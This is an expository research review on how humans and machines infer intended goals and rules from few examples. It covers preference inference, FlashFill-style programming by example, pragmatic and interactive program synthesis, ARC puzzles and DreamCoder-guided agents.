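People can often guess a goal without seeing anyone pursue it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player has to fetch a key and then reach a door, avoiding spikes and a pink monster. They told participants only to finish as quickly as possible, and said nothing about how to win. They then changed the graphics to hide different kinds of information, while the underlying game and its shortest solution stayed the same. A separate group of 120 people played each version:

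| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background textures disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
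| All of this information hidden | 20 | 40 |

Time and deaths depend on much more than knowledge of the goal, since a player who can't recognize spikes will die more often. The order in which people visited objects is better evidence of whether they knew the goal. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of 120 did when both were plain blocks.

"Touch the key, then the door" and "touch this block, then that block" are equally short programs, and here they describe the same actions. People guessed the first almost immediately because they knew what keys are for. Neither a preference for short programs nor a vocabulary in which "key" is just a label contains that knowledge. The decoy blocks suggest that people also rely on a more general assumption that anything that stands out from its surroundings is worth visiting, since the game became much harder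 when everything stood out.

Such knowledge can also mislead. Players took longer with misleading pictures than with plain blocks, although the blocks told them nothing.

In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) offer a way to separate the two kinds of knowledge. They propose that a person's understanding of other minds works like a small programming language, with operations such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks". Each social situation is a program in that language, so a limited set of operations can cover any number of people and any depth of reasoning, as in "Alice knows that Bob wants...". Facts such as the rules of noughts and crosses, or that people can't walk through walls, come from outside the language. On this view, someone who wants to build a human-fitted prior needs to collect both the operations people use to reason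 about goals and a large body of knowledge about what objects are for. The experiments with "and", "or" and "then" give evidence only about the operations.

The proposal also allows people to have different theories of mind. A young child may have one that can't represent false beliefs. Suppose a woman looks for biscuits in a cupboard, unaware that someone has moved them and left only rice. An adult infers that she wants biscuits, but such a child might conclude that she wants rice.

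### Did she want that, or was it a mistake?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how serious this problem is. They represent a person as a reward function R, which describes what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the person's policy, π = p(R). An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both p and R from it.

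Suppose Alice always books her flights the day before she leaves, when fares are highest. Each of these accounts predicts every booking she makes:

| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would do |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap flights | She means well but procrastinates | Book early |
| Nothing | She books the day before, whatever she wants | Anything |
| To book the day before | She does what she wants most | Book the day before |
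| To avoid booking the day before | She always does what she wants least | Book on any other day |
| Expensive flights | She procrastinates, and also aims for the opposite of what she wants | Find the highest fare |

The first account is the one most people would give. The next three, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *degenerate*, copy Alice's policy into the planner or the reward function. The last reverses both the planner and the reward function from the first account, so the reversals cancel out.

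The equation for choosing intentions has the same problem. Changing the signs of both U and τ leaves U/τ the same, so the predicted choices don't change either. Inverse planning avoids the reversed account only because its designers assume that τ is positive, meaning that people tend to do what they consider good for them. That assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data.

A simplicity prior doesn't solve the problem. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so every account that fits must contain enough information to reconstruct π. No account can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for π itself. A degenerate account is just that program with a few symbols added. If K is the length of the shortest description, then for every pair (p, R) that fits the policy:

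K(p_π, 0) ≤ K(p, R) + c

Here p_π is the planner that follows π regardless of the reward, 0 is the reward function of someone who wants nothing, and c is a small constant. The reversed account is also about as short as the sensible one, because it adds only two minus signs.

The proof assumes a language in which operations such as "take the negative" are short. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest description, but they would then be supplying the answer themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is usually longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify which of Alice's actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Even without this conjecture, a preference for simplicity doesn't distinguish the sensible account from its reverse.

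More examples of Alice's behaviour won't resolve the ambiguity either, because in the theorem the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation.

Looking inside the decision process might help distinguish goals that lead to the same action. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that she will probably lose. They write a short program for each case, and a reader can see at once which player is which. But this works only if variables with names like "card estimate" represent what their names suggest.

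People make judgments like these all the time, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation alone. A prior fitted to humans would have to include these assumptions, with probabilities for how people choose as well as for what they want. For example, it would have to assign a fairly high probability to procrastination and a tiny one to always doing the opposite of what one wants. A collection of goals that people invent contains no information about how people choose.

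People only partly share these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In other studies, people disagreed about which choice in a gamble was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A prior fitted to one group's judgments could therefore classify another group's deliberate choices as mistakes.

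### How often do people agree?

If people disagree about the intended goal when the examples are ambiguous, no prior fitted to those people can reliably find it. No published experiment appears to measure this directly by showing people training situations that fit several goals and asking which one the designer intended. The nearest evidence comes from visual puzzles in which people see a few pairs of coloured grids, work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and apply it to a new grid.

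Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, examined the rules that people and AI models gave for their answers to 480 such puzzles. The researchers classified each rule as intended by the designers, unintended but consistent with the examples, or inconsistent with the examples. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, break ties by the number that encoded their colour, and remove the first two. That rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. People gave the intended rule considerably more often than the models did.

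This suggests that people share some preference that narrows down the possible rules, but it probably overstates how much they agree. The designers made the puzzles easy for people, who still produced the right grid only 73% of the time. The study also included people's rules only for puzzles they had solved, so it missed most of the people who misunderstood the puzzles.

*Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving* (Ahn, Do and colleagues, 2026) shows people's mistakes more clearly. The study gave 75 puzzles to 260 people, with up to three attempts at each. Average accuracy was about 90% in a supervised group of 40 and 80% in an online group of 220. Many of the people who were wrong submitted the same wrong grid, even if they had reached it by different steps, so people can agree on an answer that the puzzle's designer did not intend.

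People could disagree more about goals than about these puzzles, because there is often no single right answer to what someone should want. When Davidson and colleagues asked people to rate invented games, the raters agreed only weakly about qualities such as fun and human-likeness.

CoinRun would make a simple test of how people infer goals. Researchers could show people levels with the coin against the end wall, then one with the coin on a ledge, and ask where the player should go. Replacing the coin with a plain grey square would show how much people's agreement depends on knowing what coins are for. If 70% of people chose the coin and 30% the wall, a prior fitted to human judgments should give the coin goal a probability of about 0.7, and a learner using it would have good reason to ask which goal was intended before acting.

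## How well do program priors recover what a user meant from a few examples?

In *programming by example*, a person with a rule in mind gives the right output for a few inputs, and a system searches for a program to handle the rest. The person can then check whether each new output is the one they wanted. Spreadsheet users run a version of this test when they let software guess a rule from one or two cases.

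### How FlashFill fills a column

The best-known system is FlashFill, which has been part of Microsoft Excel since 2013. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, describes the original algorithm. Programs in its DSL build an output by joining pieces, each of which is either fixed text or a stretch copied from the input. They locate a stretch by patterns such as "a number" or "a hyphen", or by counting characters. They can also loop, and can treat rows differently depending on which patterns the rows contain. One user of an Excel help forum wanted the quantity from product descriptions, such as "15Z" from "BTR KRNL WK CORN 15Z". In simplified notation, the program for this is:

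```
copy(column 1, from: just before the first number, to: the end)
```

When the user types an output, the system first collects every program in the language that produces it, except some with complicated loops. Even a short piece of output can be produced in many ways. For example, the "706" in "425-706-7709" is the second number, the text between the two hyphens, and the second-to-last run of letters or digits. A 12-character output can also be cut into pieces in 2,048 ways, but it contains only 78 different stretches of text. The system therefore works out once how to produce each stretch and stores the results as a graph, with positions in the output as nodes and stretches as edges. Every path from the start of the output to the end is a program.

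If the user gives a second example, the system keeps only the programs that produce both outputs. If no program does, it sorts the examples into as few groups as it can and looks for a condition that separates them, such as whether the cell contains a slash.

Finally, the system ranks the surviving programs and fills the column using the best one. It also runs the others on every row and highlights the cells where the programs' outputs differ, so the user knows which to check. Any correction becomes a new example. On more than 100 real tasks, Gulwani's prototype never needed more than four rounds.

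The system only needs to find a program that fills the user's spreadsheet correctly, even if the user would have written a different one. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to count visits to web pages in a "pictures" folder. His examples copied the number of visits if the link contained "pictures" and gave 0 otherwise. The system's language had no pattern for the word "pictures", so the system found a program that checked whether the link contained at least six slashes, which was true of all the pictures links in his data and no others.

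The rule "at least six slashes" is short and easy to read, but it is a proxy for what the user meant. It would miss a picture page stored one folder higher. With a pattern for "pictures", the system could have found the intended rule, much as a term for odd integers would have helped Utgoff and Mitchell's learner.

### Learning which programs people want

The original ranking was a hand-written form of Occam's razor. Programs ranked higher if they had fewer pieces, used patterns instead of fixed character counts, and copied text from the input instead of inserting fixed text. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) shows how this can go wrong when a user wants to put "Mr." before each name in a column and types "Mr. Roger" next to "Roger". More than ten million programs fit this example. The "M" has to be fixed text because "Roger" has no "m", but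 the "r" could be copied from "Roger", and the ranking favors copying. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar system that was shown "Richard Feynman" becoming "Mr Feynman" and then turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram".

Treating single letters as fixed text would solve this problem, but it would fail for another user who wants to turn "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", because the "M" has to come from the input.

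Singh and Gulwani therefore learned the ranking from real tasks. A program's score is a weighted sum of its features, like the score that Davidson and colleagues fitted to invented games. The features include the length of a copied stretch, whether the pieces next to it are fixed text, and how common its patterns are. Each task came with five examples. A program counted as correct if it fitted all five, and as wrong if it fitted only some. Training adjusted the weights so that some correct program outranked every wrong one on as many tasks as possible.

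In one test on 123 tasks that the training had not used, the two rankings compared as follows:

| | Hand-written ranking | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks learned from one example | 0 | 91 |
| Tasks learned from one or two examples | 18 | 110 |
| Tasks that needed all five examples | 72 | 4 |

The average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 to 1.48. Both rankings covered the same programs, so the improvement came entirely from the weights, as it did with the refitted coin grammar. This is good evidence that a prior fitted to what people want can work better than a general preference for simplicity.

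The comparison of the two rankings is weaker evidence about readability, because the programs were equally readable under both and users normally see only the outputs. The training and test tasks also came from the same sources, the Excel team and help forums, so the learned weights might not suit other kinds of work. A proxy like the slash-counting program would have counted as correct whenever it fitted all five examples.

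### Why did the user choose that example?

A system can also learn from the fact that a person picked the examples. The size principle treats examples as random draws from the concept, whereas *pragmatic synthesis* assumes that the user picked them to help the system find the right program.

Pu and colleagues took the idea from a model of conversation. Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023), in *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, explain it with three cartoon faces: one plain, one with glasses, and one with glasses and a hat. Someone describes one of the faces as "glasses". The model works out which face they mean in three steps:

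1. A *literal listener* gives equal probability to every face that fits the word. "Glasses" fits two faces, so each gets 1/2. "Hat" would fit only one.
2. A *pragmatic speaker* chooses each word in proportion to the probability that the literal listener would then pick the right face. For the face with both items, that probability is 1 for "hat" and 1/2 for "glasses", so the speaker says "hat" two-thirds of the time and "glasses" one-third. For the face with only glasses, the speaker always says "glasses".
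3. A *pragmatic listener* applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. "Glasses" has a probability of 1 if the speaker means the face with only glasses and 1/3 if they mean the other, so the listener gives the first face a probability of 3/4.

In programming by example, programs take the place of faces and examples take the place of words. For a program h and examples D, the three steps are:

L₀(h | D) ∝ 1 if h fits D, and 0 otherwise

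S₁(D | h) ∝ L₀(h | D)

L₁(h | D) ∝ S₁(D | h)

*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (2023) describes a user who gives the string "01" as an example of the pattern they want. The string fits both "zeros, then exactly one 1" and "zeros, then any number of 1s". The pragmatic listener ranks the first higher, because a user who wanted the second might have given a string with no 1s.

Vaithilingam and colleagues had 30 people communicate patterns like these to a pragmatic system and to a literal one. When people could give only strings that matched the pattern, they succeeded 95% of the time with the pragmatic system and 51% with the literal one. To do well with the literal system, they also had to give strings that did not match, which they found mentally demanding. In an earlier study by Pu and colleagues, 48 people placed symbols on a grid to get a system to reproduce a pattern,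 and they also communicated more efficiently with the pragmatic version.

*Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers* (2023) notes that this approach needs neither examples from people nor an explicit prior over programs. But the basic method takes a lot of computation because it compares every program with every possible example. Vaithilingam and colleagues limited their system to 350 patterns and strings of up to ten digits.

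Pragmatic reasoning would not help determine whether the goal is the coin or the end wall. Suppose a teacher can show either a level with the coin against the wall or one with the coin on a ledge. A literal listener would assign the correct goal a probability of 1/2 after seeing the wall level and 1 after seeing the ledge level. A teacher who chooses levels in proportion to these probabilities would show the wall level a third of the time under either goal, so seeing it favours neither.

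### Asking the user a question

A system can ask for better examples instead of interpreting the given ones more cleverly. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) proposes a way to choose what to ask. Its system searches for programs in Python, a general-purpose language, and takes its prior from a language model. Since language models learn from code that people wrote, this prior is loosely human-fitted.

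A Python program either produces the right output for an example or doesn't, so after examples D the posterior for a program f is:

p(f | D) = p⁰(f) × [1 if f fits every example in D, otherwise 0] / Z

Here p⁰ is the prior, and Z is the total prior probability of all the programs that fit. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs always behave alike, so the system samples inputs (64 in the main experiments) and puts programs that agree on all of them into the same class.

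At each step, the system asks for the output of whichever sampled input is expected to reduce its uncertainty about the class the most. Because the programs are deterministic, this is the input whose answer is hardest to predict:

next input = the x that maximizes −Σ p(y | x, D) log₂ p(y | x, D)

The sum runs over the possible answers y. If half the probability is on programs that answer "A" and half on programs that answer "B", the question yields one bit of information on average. If 99% is on "A", it yields only about 0.08 bits. The system stops as soon as one class has more than half the probability, and returns a program from that class.

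Chan and Cotterell prove a limit on the number of questions, T. Let p be the probability that the target program's class has at the start, and suppose p is at most 1/2. Let γ be the smallest number of bits that any answer is guaranteed to provide. Then:

T ≤ ⌊(1/γ) log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1

The brackets mean rounding down. Since the class is at least as probable as the target program f\* alone, the limit is of order (1/γ) log(1/p⁰(f\*)). If every answer provides at least one bit, a target with a prior probability of one in a thousand takes at most 9 questions, and one in a million takes at most 19. A poor prior therefore adds relatively few questions, as long as the system keeps asking informative ones.

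But the system may stop too early. Each answer rules out some classes without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. So the system returns the wrong class exactly when a wrong class fits every answer so far and has a higher prior probability than the target's class. If no class starts out more probable than the target's, the system always returns the right one.

In the coin game, one choice of human-fitted weights gave the coin goal a probability of 0.84. If the designer wanted the agent to reach the end wall instead, the system would still return the coin goal without asking anything, because that goal has more than half the probability. One question about a ledge level would have ruled out the coin goal.

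### What happened on CodeARC

Chan and Cotterell tested the method on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions with their names removed. A solver sees a few examples, can ask for the outputs of other inputs, and has to write a function that behaves the same way. In this experiment it could see at most 30 examples in total. The comparison was with the same language model working alone, which chose its own questions, decided when to stop, and could have two candidate programs checked. These are the results when the solver started with one example:

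| Language model | Accuracy, model alone | Accuracy, new method | Examples, model alone | Examples, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13% | 17% | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 13% | 21% | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 19.5 | 9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 33% | 11.1 | 10.8 |
| Olmo3-7B | 6% | 24% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 24% | 17% | 16.2 | 13.5 |

The largest saving was 10.5 examples, with Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gain in accuracy was 22 percentage points, when Olmo3-7B started with ten examples. Ministral-8B became less accurate with the new method in both settings.

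These models are small and far weaker than the best current ones, so their low scores are weak evidence of what the approach could achieve today. The reasons for the failures are more informative. Depending on the model, 13% to 49% of runs ended because none of the programs the model had proposed fitted the examples, and another 34% to 63% returned a wrong program. In runs that returned a program, the system had seen fewer than three examples on average, including the initial one.

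It stopped so early because the prior was *miscalibrated*. For every model, the class with the highest prior probability was correct far less often than that probability implied. Chan and Cotterell note that the benchmark's functions may not be the ones people would find most plausible, so the same prior might be better calibrated for ordinary users' requests.

Better questions didn't solve this problem. The query rule needed about one fewer example per run than asking about random inputs, but it made no consistent difference to accuracy. Asking some questions was still better than asking none. With Qwen2.5-32B, for example, accuracy was 22% when the system immediately returned a program from the most probable class and 33% when it asked questions first. A designer who uses a human-fitted prior therefore needs to check its confidence as well as its ranking. A simple precaution would be to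 have the system require a probability well above one half before it stops asking questions.

### Right grid, wrong rule

Spreadsheet tasks and Python functions rarely reveal whether a system has found the same concept as the user. The coloured-grid puzzles from the previous section were designed to test this. They come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, and from ConceptARC, a simpler set. ARC's puzzles are meant to need only knowledge that people share about objects, numbers and basic geometry.

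People do seem to use that knowledge. According to Beger and colleagues' summary, LeGris and colleagues collected the rules people wrote for ARC puzzles and found that these rules relied on objects, geometry and number, as Chollet intended. But such concepts are hard to put into a DSL. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) points out that even what counts as an object can depend on the context.

AI models have improved quickly on ARC puzzles. The best entry in a 2024 competition solved about 54% of a private set, and an early version of OpenAI's o3 then solved 88% of a similar set. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

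Beger and colleagues asked whether models that get the right answers have learned the intended rules. On ConceptARC puzzles, with the grids given as text, o3 produced the right grid 76% of the time, slightly more often than people did. But about 27% of its right grids came with a rule that was unintended or wrong, compared with about 7% of people's. In one puzzle, people picked the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the least frequent values, sort them, and return the second smallest, which also happened to give the right answer.

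Sorting colours makes sense only because the text version represents each colour as a digit from 0 to 9. The designers chose the digits arbitrarily, but a model can order them as easily as it can find the middle of a row. People saw coloured squares, which have no such order. As with the red and green channels in the maze experiments, the input format created proxies that the designers hadn't thought of. No one has tested whether people given the digits would use the same shortcuts.

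The gap between people and o3 might also be smaller than it looks. The researchers couldn't classify about 19% of people's rules for correctly solved puzzles, often because the rules were unclear or missing. If all of those rules were unintended, people's share of unintended rules would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the comparison depends a lot on how clearly people wrote down their rules.

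A newer test gives more chances to catch a wrong rule because each puzzle has ten test grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates puzzles from a layout, a selector that picks out objects, and an action to perform on them. They made 1,600 new puzzles with three examples each, and checked by hand that the examples were enough to identify the rule. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the open models they tested, solved 63% of the test grids, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

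If a model either found the right rule and applied it perfectly or failed on every grid, it would solve all ten grids in about 63% of puzzles. If its errors were independent from grid to grid, it would solve all ten in only about 1%. The actual result is between the two. Some errors could come from rules that fit the three examples but fail on certain new grids, and others from mistakes in applying the right rule, but the scores alone aren't enough to tell these apart.

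Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent puzzles internally. The representations clustered mainly by the operation a puzzle required, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, and less by the concepts people had used to organize the benchmark, such as "inside and outside". A puzzle about recolouring everything inside a box was therefore more likely to be near other recolouring puzzles than near other puzzles about boxes.

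### Write a program or just give the answer?

There are two ways to solve these puzzles. *Program induction* finds an explicit rule and runs it on the new grid, while *direct prediction* produces the new grid without first finding one. Direct prediction has done well in competition, including in the 54% entry, which used a language model fine-tuned on ARC-style puzzles and trained further during the test.

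Beger and colleagues asked models for both a rule and a grid, so their results suggest where each approach would fail. When the models saw pictures of the grids instead of text, they often described the intended rule but produced the wrong grid. With access to Python, o3 gave the intended rule for 40% of puzzles and the right grid for 29%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 24% and 6%. Running the rule as a program would prevent mistakes in applying it, but it wouldn't stop models from misreading the size of the grid, which was also common.

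With text, the more worrying failures were correct grids produced by unintended rules. The stated rule matched the model's grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined, so turning these rules into programs would usually reproduce the shortcut. But a person could read the program and notice that it sorts colours by number, which they would have no reason to suspect from the grid alone.

### What changes when the learner is an agent?

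In a spreadsheet, the system already has every row it must fill, so it can compare the candidate programs on all of them before the user relies on the results. The designer of an agent usually can't do this, because they have no list of the situations the agent will face.

Sampling situations doesn't fully replace the list. For Chan and Cotterell's method, suppose that f is in the target's class, so the two agree on all N sampled inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new inputs from the same source is at most:

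(ln(1/p⁰(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / N

With N = 64, δ = 0.05 and a prior probability of one in a thousand, this bound is about 15%. But the bound applies only to inputs from the same source as the sample. If a level generator always puts the coin against the end wall, the method will put "reach the coin" and "reach the end wall" in the same class and never ask which one the designer meant.

Asking users what they meant is also harder for an agent's goal than for a spreadsheet. A spreadsheet user can answer a question by typing a few characters, but someone answering a question about an agent may have to build a new level and demonstrate what to do in it, or compare two long recordings of behaviour. This is manageable when the task is to reach a coin on a ledge, but not when the task takes weeks.

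FlashFill and a CoinRun agent also receive different inputs. FlashFill receives text already divided into characters, and its designers gave it names for useful patterns such as numbers and hyphens. A CoinRun agent receives pixels, so something must recognize the coin before the agent can use a program like reach(coin). Even tidy symbols can introduce unintended rules, as the digits in ConceptARC did, and a learned recognizer could introduce more.

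A FlashFill program determines everything the system does, so finding the right program solves the task. A program that expresses an agent's goal only scores outcomes, and something else has to choose the actions. In CoinRun, the reward function already expressed the intended goal, but the agents still learned to move right. So recovering the intended goal from examples would not be enough unless the prior also influenced the policy the agent learned.

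## Can a neural agent be taught the abstractions people use?

A designer with a good prior over goals still has to build it into the agent. One option is to keep a neural network as the policy but train it to use the abstractions people use, such as "a line" or "a U shape". Kumar and colleagues first tried this directly in their 2022 study of hidden patterns on a grid.

An earlier experiment had suggested that ordinary training wouldn't be enough. In *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020) used a simple grammar to generate 7×7 grids whose red tiles formed chains, trees or loops. The player starts with one red tile showing and uncovers others one at a time, trying to find all the red tiles and as few blue ones as possible. The team also made control grids without the grammar but with similar local statistics, such as how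 often neighbouring tiles match.

People did better on the grammar's grids than on the control grids. Agents did better on the control grids, even though each agent had played a million games on the kind of grid it was tested on and the people had played none. In one example, people who realized that the red tiles formed a chain followed it without a mistake, while agents kept trying tiles off the chain. The agents had apparently learned which tiles tend to occur together, but not the rule that produced them.

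### Grids that people find simple

In the 2022 study, the patterns came from people. The researchers showed 272 participants 4×4 grids of red and white tiles with one tile covered, and asked what colour it should be if a very simple rule described the grid. The next person saw the grid with that answer filled in and a different tile covered. If people share a prior over grids and answer according to it, a long series of these guesses produces each grid about as often as its probability under that prior. The researchers ran 100 series of 240 guesses and kept the 500 most frequent grids, many of which showed lines, squares and other connected shapes. Because the question mentioned a very simple rule, these grids reflect what people consider simple, which may differ from what they expect to see.

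To make control grids, the researchers trained a small network on the human grids to predict a covered tile from the other 15, which it did with over 99% accuracy. They then used the network to replace the tiles in random grids one by one, going over each grid 20 times. The resulting grids had statistics similar to those of the human grids but reflected the network's bias.

Fifty people played the tile game on each kind of grid, and again they did better on the human grids. The plain agent, a network with a memory of its earlier moves, did better on the control grids, even after training for a million games on human grids alone.

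### How DreamCoder builds a library

The programs in the study came from DreamCoder, a system that solves problems by writing programs and adds new operations to its own language as it goes. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, describe a cycle with three phases:

1. While "awake", the system searches for programs that solve each task. A neural network called the *recognition model* looks at the task and suggests which operations to try first. The system keeps up to five programs per task, preferring those that are short in its current language.
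2. In the first "sleep" phase, the system looks for pieces that its programs have in common and adds the most useful ones to its library.
3. In the second, it trains the recognition model on the tasks it has solved and on "dreams", which are random programs written with the new library.

A piece of code is useful if storing it reduces the combined length of the library and all the programs. If six programs contain the same five commands, writing them out each time takes 30 symbols, while storing them once and calling them six times takes 11. DreamCoder can also find shared pieces that aren't visible in the original programs. A program that doubles every number in a list may have little text in common with one that subtracts 1 from every number, so DreamCoder rewrites both in equivalent forms until "do this to each item" appears in each.

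New operations can build on earlier ones. In one run, DreamCoder learned to filter a list, then to find its largest item, then its nth largest. It could then use that last operation to sort a list in five function calls. The same program takes 32 calls in the original language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it there by brute force would take more than 10^72 years. Before learning, DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems within ten minutes; after learning, it solved 79.6%.

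Kumar and colleagues had DreamCoder write pen-drawing programs for the grids. Besides the basic pen commands, the language had a command that ran part of a program and then returned the pen to where it started. One function that DreamCoder added to its library drew the figure that people called a "U shape". Grids that people described more briefly also tended to have shorter programs, but this correlation was significant only when DreamCoder could extend its library. In this small domain, compressing programs produced abstractions that overlapped with people's.

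### Predicting a description while playing

To pass these abstractions on to the agent, the researchers added a term to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = L_reward + c × L_description

L_reward is the usual loss for learning from reward. L_description is the average squared error in the agent's prediction of an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the hidden grid. The coefficient c sets how much this error counts. The agent sees only the tiles it has uncovered, so to predict the embedding it has to guess the whole pattern from a part.

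People wrote 9 to 12 descriptions of each of the 500 grids, and a language model converted each description into an embedding of 768 numbers. For comparison, the researchers also used synthetic descriptions that listed only the row and column of every red tile. The program embeddings came from the last hidden layer of DreamCoder's recognition model, so the agent never saw a program's text. A final group of agents, the *autoencoder* condition, predicted the colours of all the tiles directly.

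The researchers trained 15 agents in each condition, always on human grids, and tested them on new grids of both kinds. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the kind of grid made no difference:

| What the agent predicted | Grids on which it did better | p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Control | < 0.0001 |
| All the tiles (autoencoder) | No significant difference | 0.252 |
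| Synthetic descriptions | Control | 0.0016 |
| Human descriptions | Human | < 0.0001 |
| Programs, no library learning | No significant difference | 0.11 |
| Programs, with library learning | Human | < 0.0001 |

Predicting the tiles or the synthetic descriptions improved performance on both kinds of grid. Agents that predicted human descriptions did better than the plain agent on human grids but worse on control grids (p = 0.021). The human descriptions seem to have biased the agents toward the patterns that people expect, which hurt performance when those patterns were absent. A general gain in skill should have improved performance on both kinds of grid.

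The agents that learned from programs without a library did slightly better on human grids, but 15 agents were too few to establish that the difference was real. In another control, agents predicted the hidden layer of a generic network trained to fill in missing tiles, and they improved on both kinds of grid. DreamCoder's recognition model differed from that network in architecture and training data as well as task, so the success of the library condition doesn't show that program structure alone was responsible.

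In *Using Natural Language to Guide Meta-Learning Agents towards Human-like Inductive Biases*, Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues also ran a language-only version of the study, for which they asked people to describe each grid in as few words as possible. Agents trained on these short descriptions did better than people on human grids. On control grids, they did worse than both people and a rule that picks at random among covered tiles next to a red one. The agents' bias can therefore become stronger than the human bias it is meant to copy.

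### Expecting a U is different from wanting one

The goal in these experiments was always to find the red tiles, and training left no ambiguity about it. The human and control grids differed in where the red tiles were likely to be. When the language-trained agents did worse on control grids, they were pursuing the intended goal less skilfully, which is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralization. The experiments therefore show that descriptions and programs can change a network's priors, but they don't test whether an agent will pursue the coin or the end wall after the coin moves.

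Applying the method to goals would also take more than new descriptions. In the tile game, the description changes with the grid, so the agent has to use the tiles to predict it. In CoinRun, "get the coin" describes the goal of every level, so a network could learn to output the same embedding regardless of what is on the screen, and it would learn nothing about coins from the extra loss. A designer could avoid this by training one agent on many games with different goals, or by having the agent predict descriptions of the levels, such as "a coin behind two crates". Predicting level descriptions would encourage the network to represent coins, but the agent might still not pursue them.

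The programs in this method shape the network during training but don't constrain it afterwards. The designer could delete the layers that predict the embedding, and the agent would play exactly as before. An agent could also predict the right program embedding and choose actions that have little to do with it.

The setting is also tiny, since a 4×4 grid has only 65,536 possible colourings. Kumar and colleagues wrote the drawing language by hand, and they regard the need to write a new one for each domain as an important limitation. They also expect that collecting enough human descriptions would become too expensive in larger environments. They reproduced the 2020 study's contrast between people and plain agents using a different training algorithm, but no independent team appears to have published a replication of the main result, that predicting human descriptions or library programs reverses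 the agents' preference.

### Which abstractions are worth keeping?

Agents may soon not need hand-written abstractions. *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents* (Ahmed, Irie and colleagues, 2026) presents TheoryCoder-2, which uses a language model to create reusable abstractions from experience and then plans with them. In environments that included the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it learned from less experience than other program-writing agents and solved tasks that they couldn't. Language can also guide the learning of program libraries. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Wong and others on learning these libraries together with natural-language descriptions.

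A library learned from past tasks may still differ from the one a person would build. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) had 60 people construct a series of geometric patterns from simple shapes and let them save any intermediate shape for later use. DreamCoder-style compression saves pieces that would have shortened the solutions to past tasks, but the researchers suspected that people save pieces they expect to need.

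To tell these apart, they gave half the participants patterns in groups of four. All four patterns in a group contained the same hidden shape, combined with another shape in different ways, and none was a useful starting point for the others. The best thing to save was therefore the hidden shape, which participants had to recognize before it had recurred much. What people saved reflected this structure, but neither DreamCoder-style compression nor the language model GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting reproduced their choices.

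This difference could matter for goals. In the original CoinRun levels, reaching the coin and reaching the end wall always happen together. A learner that compresses only past levels would save symbols by storing the two as one operation. A person who expects coins to appear elsewhere would store "reach the coin" separately, so they would already have a short program to use when the coin moved.

### Does a distilled prior survive training?

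Researchers can also start from an explicit prior over programs and train a network to behave as if it had that prior, a process called *distillation*. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2023) did this for artificial languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. Their prior favoured languages with short definitions. In each round, they drew a language from the prior, trained a copy of the network on some of the language's strings and tested the copy on others. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn better.

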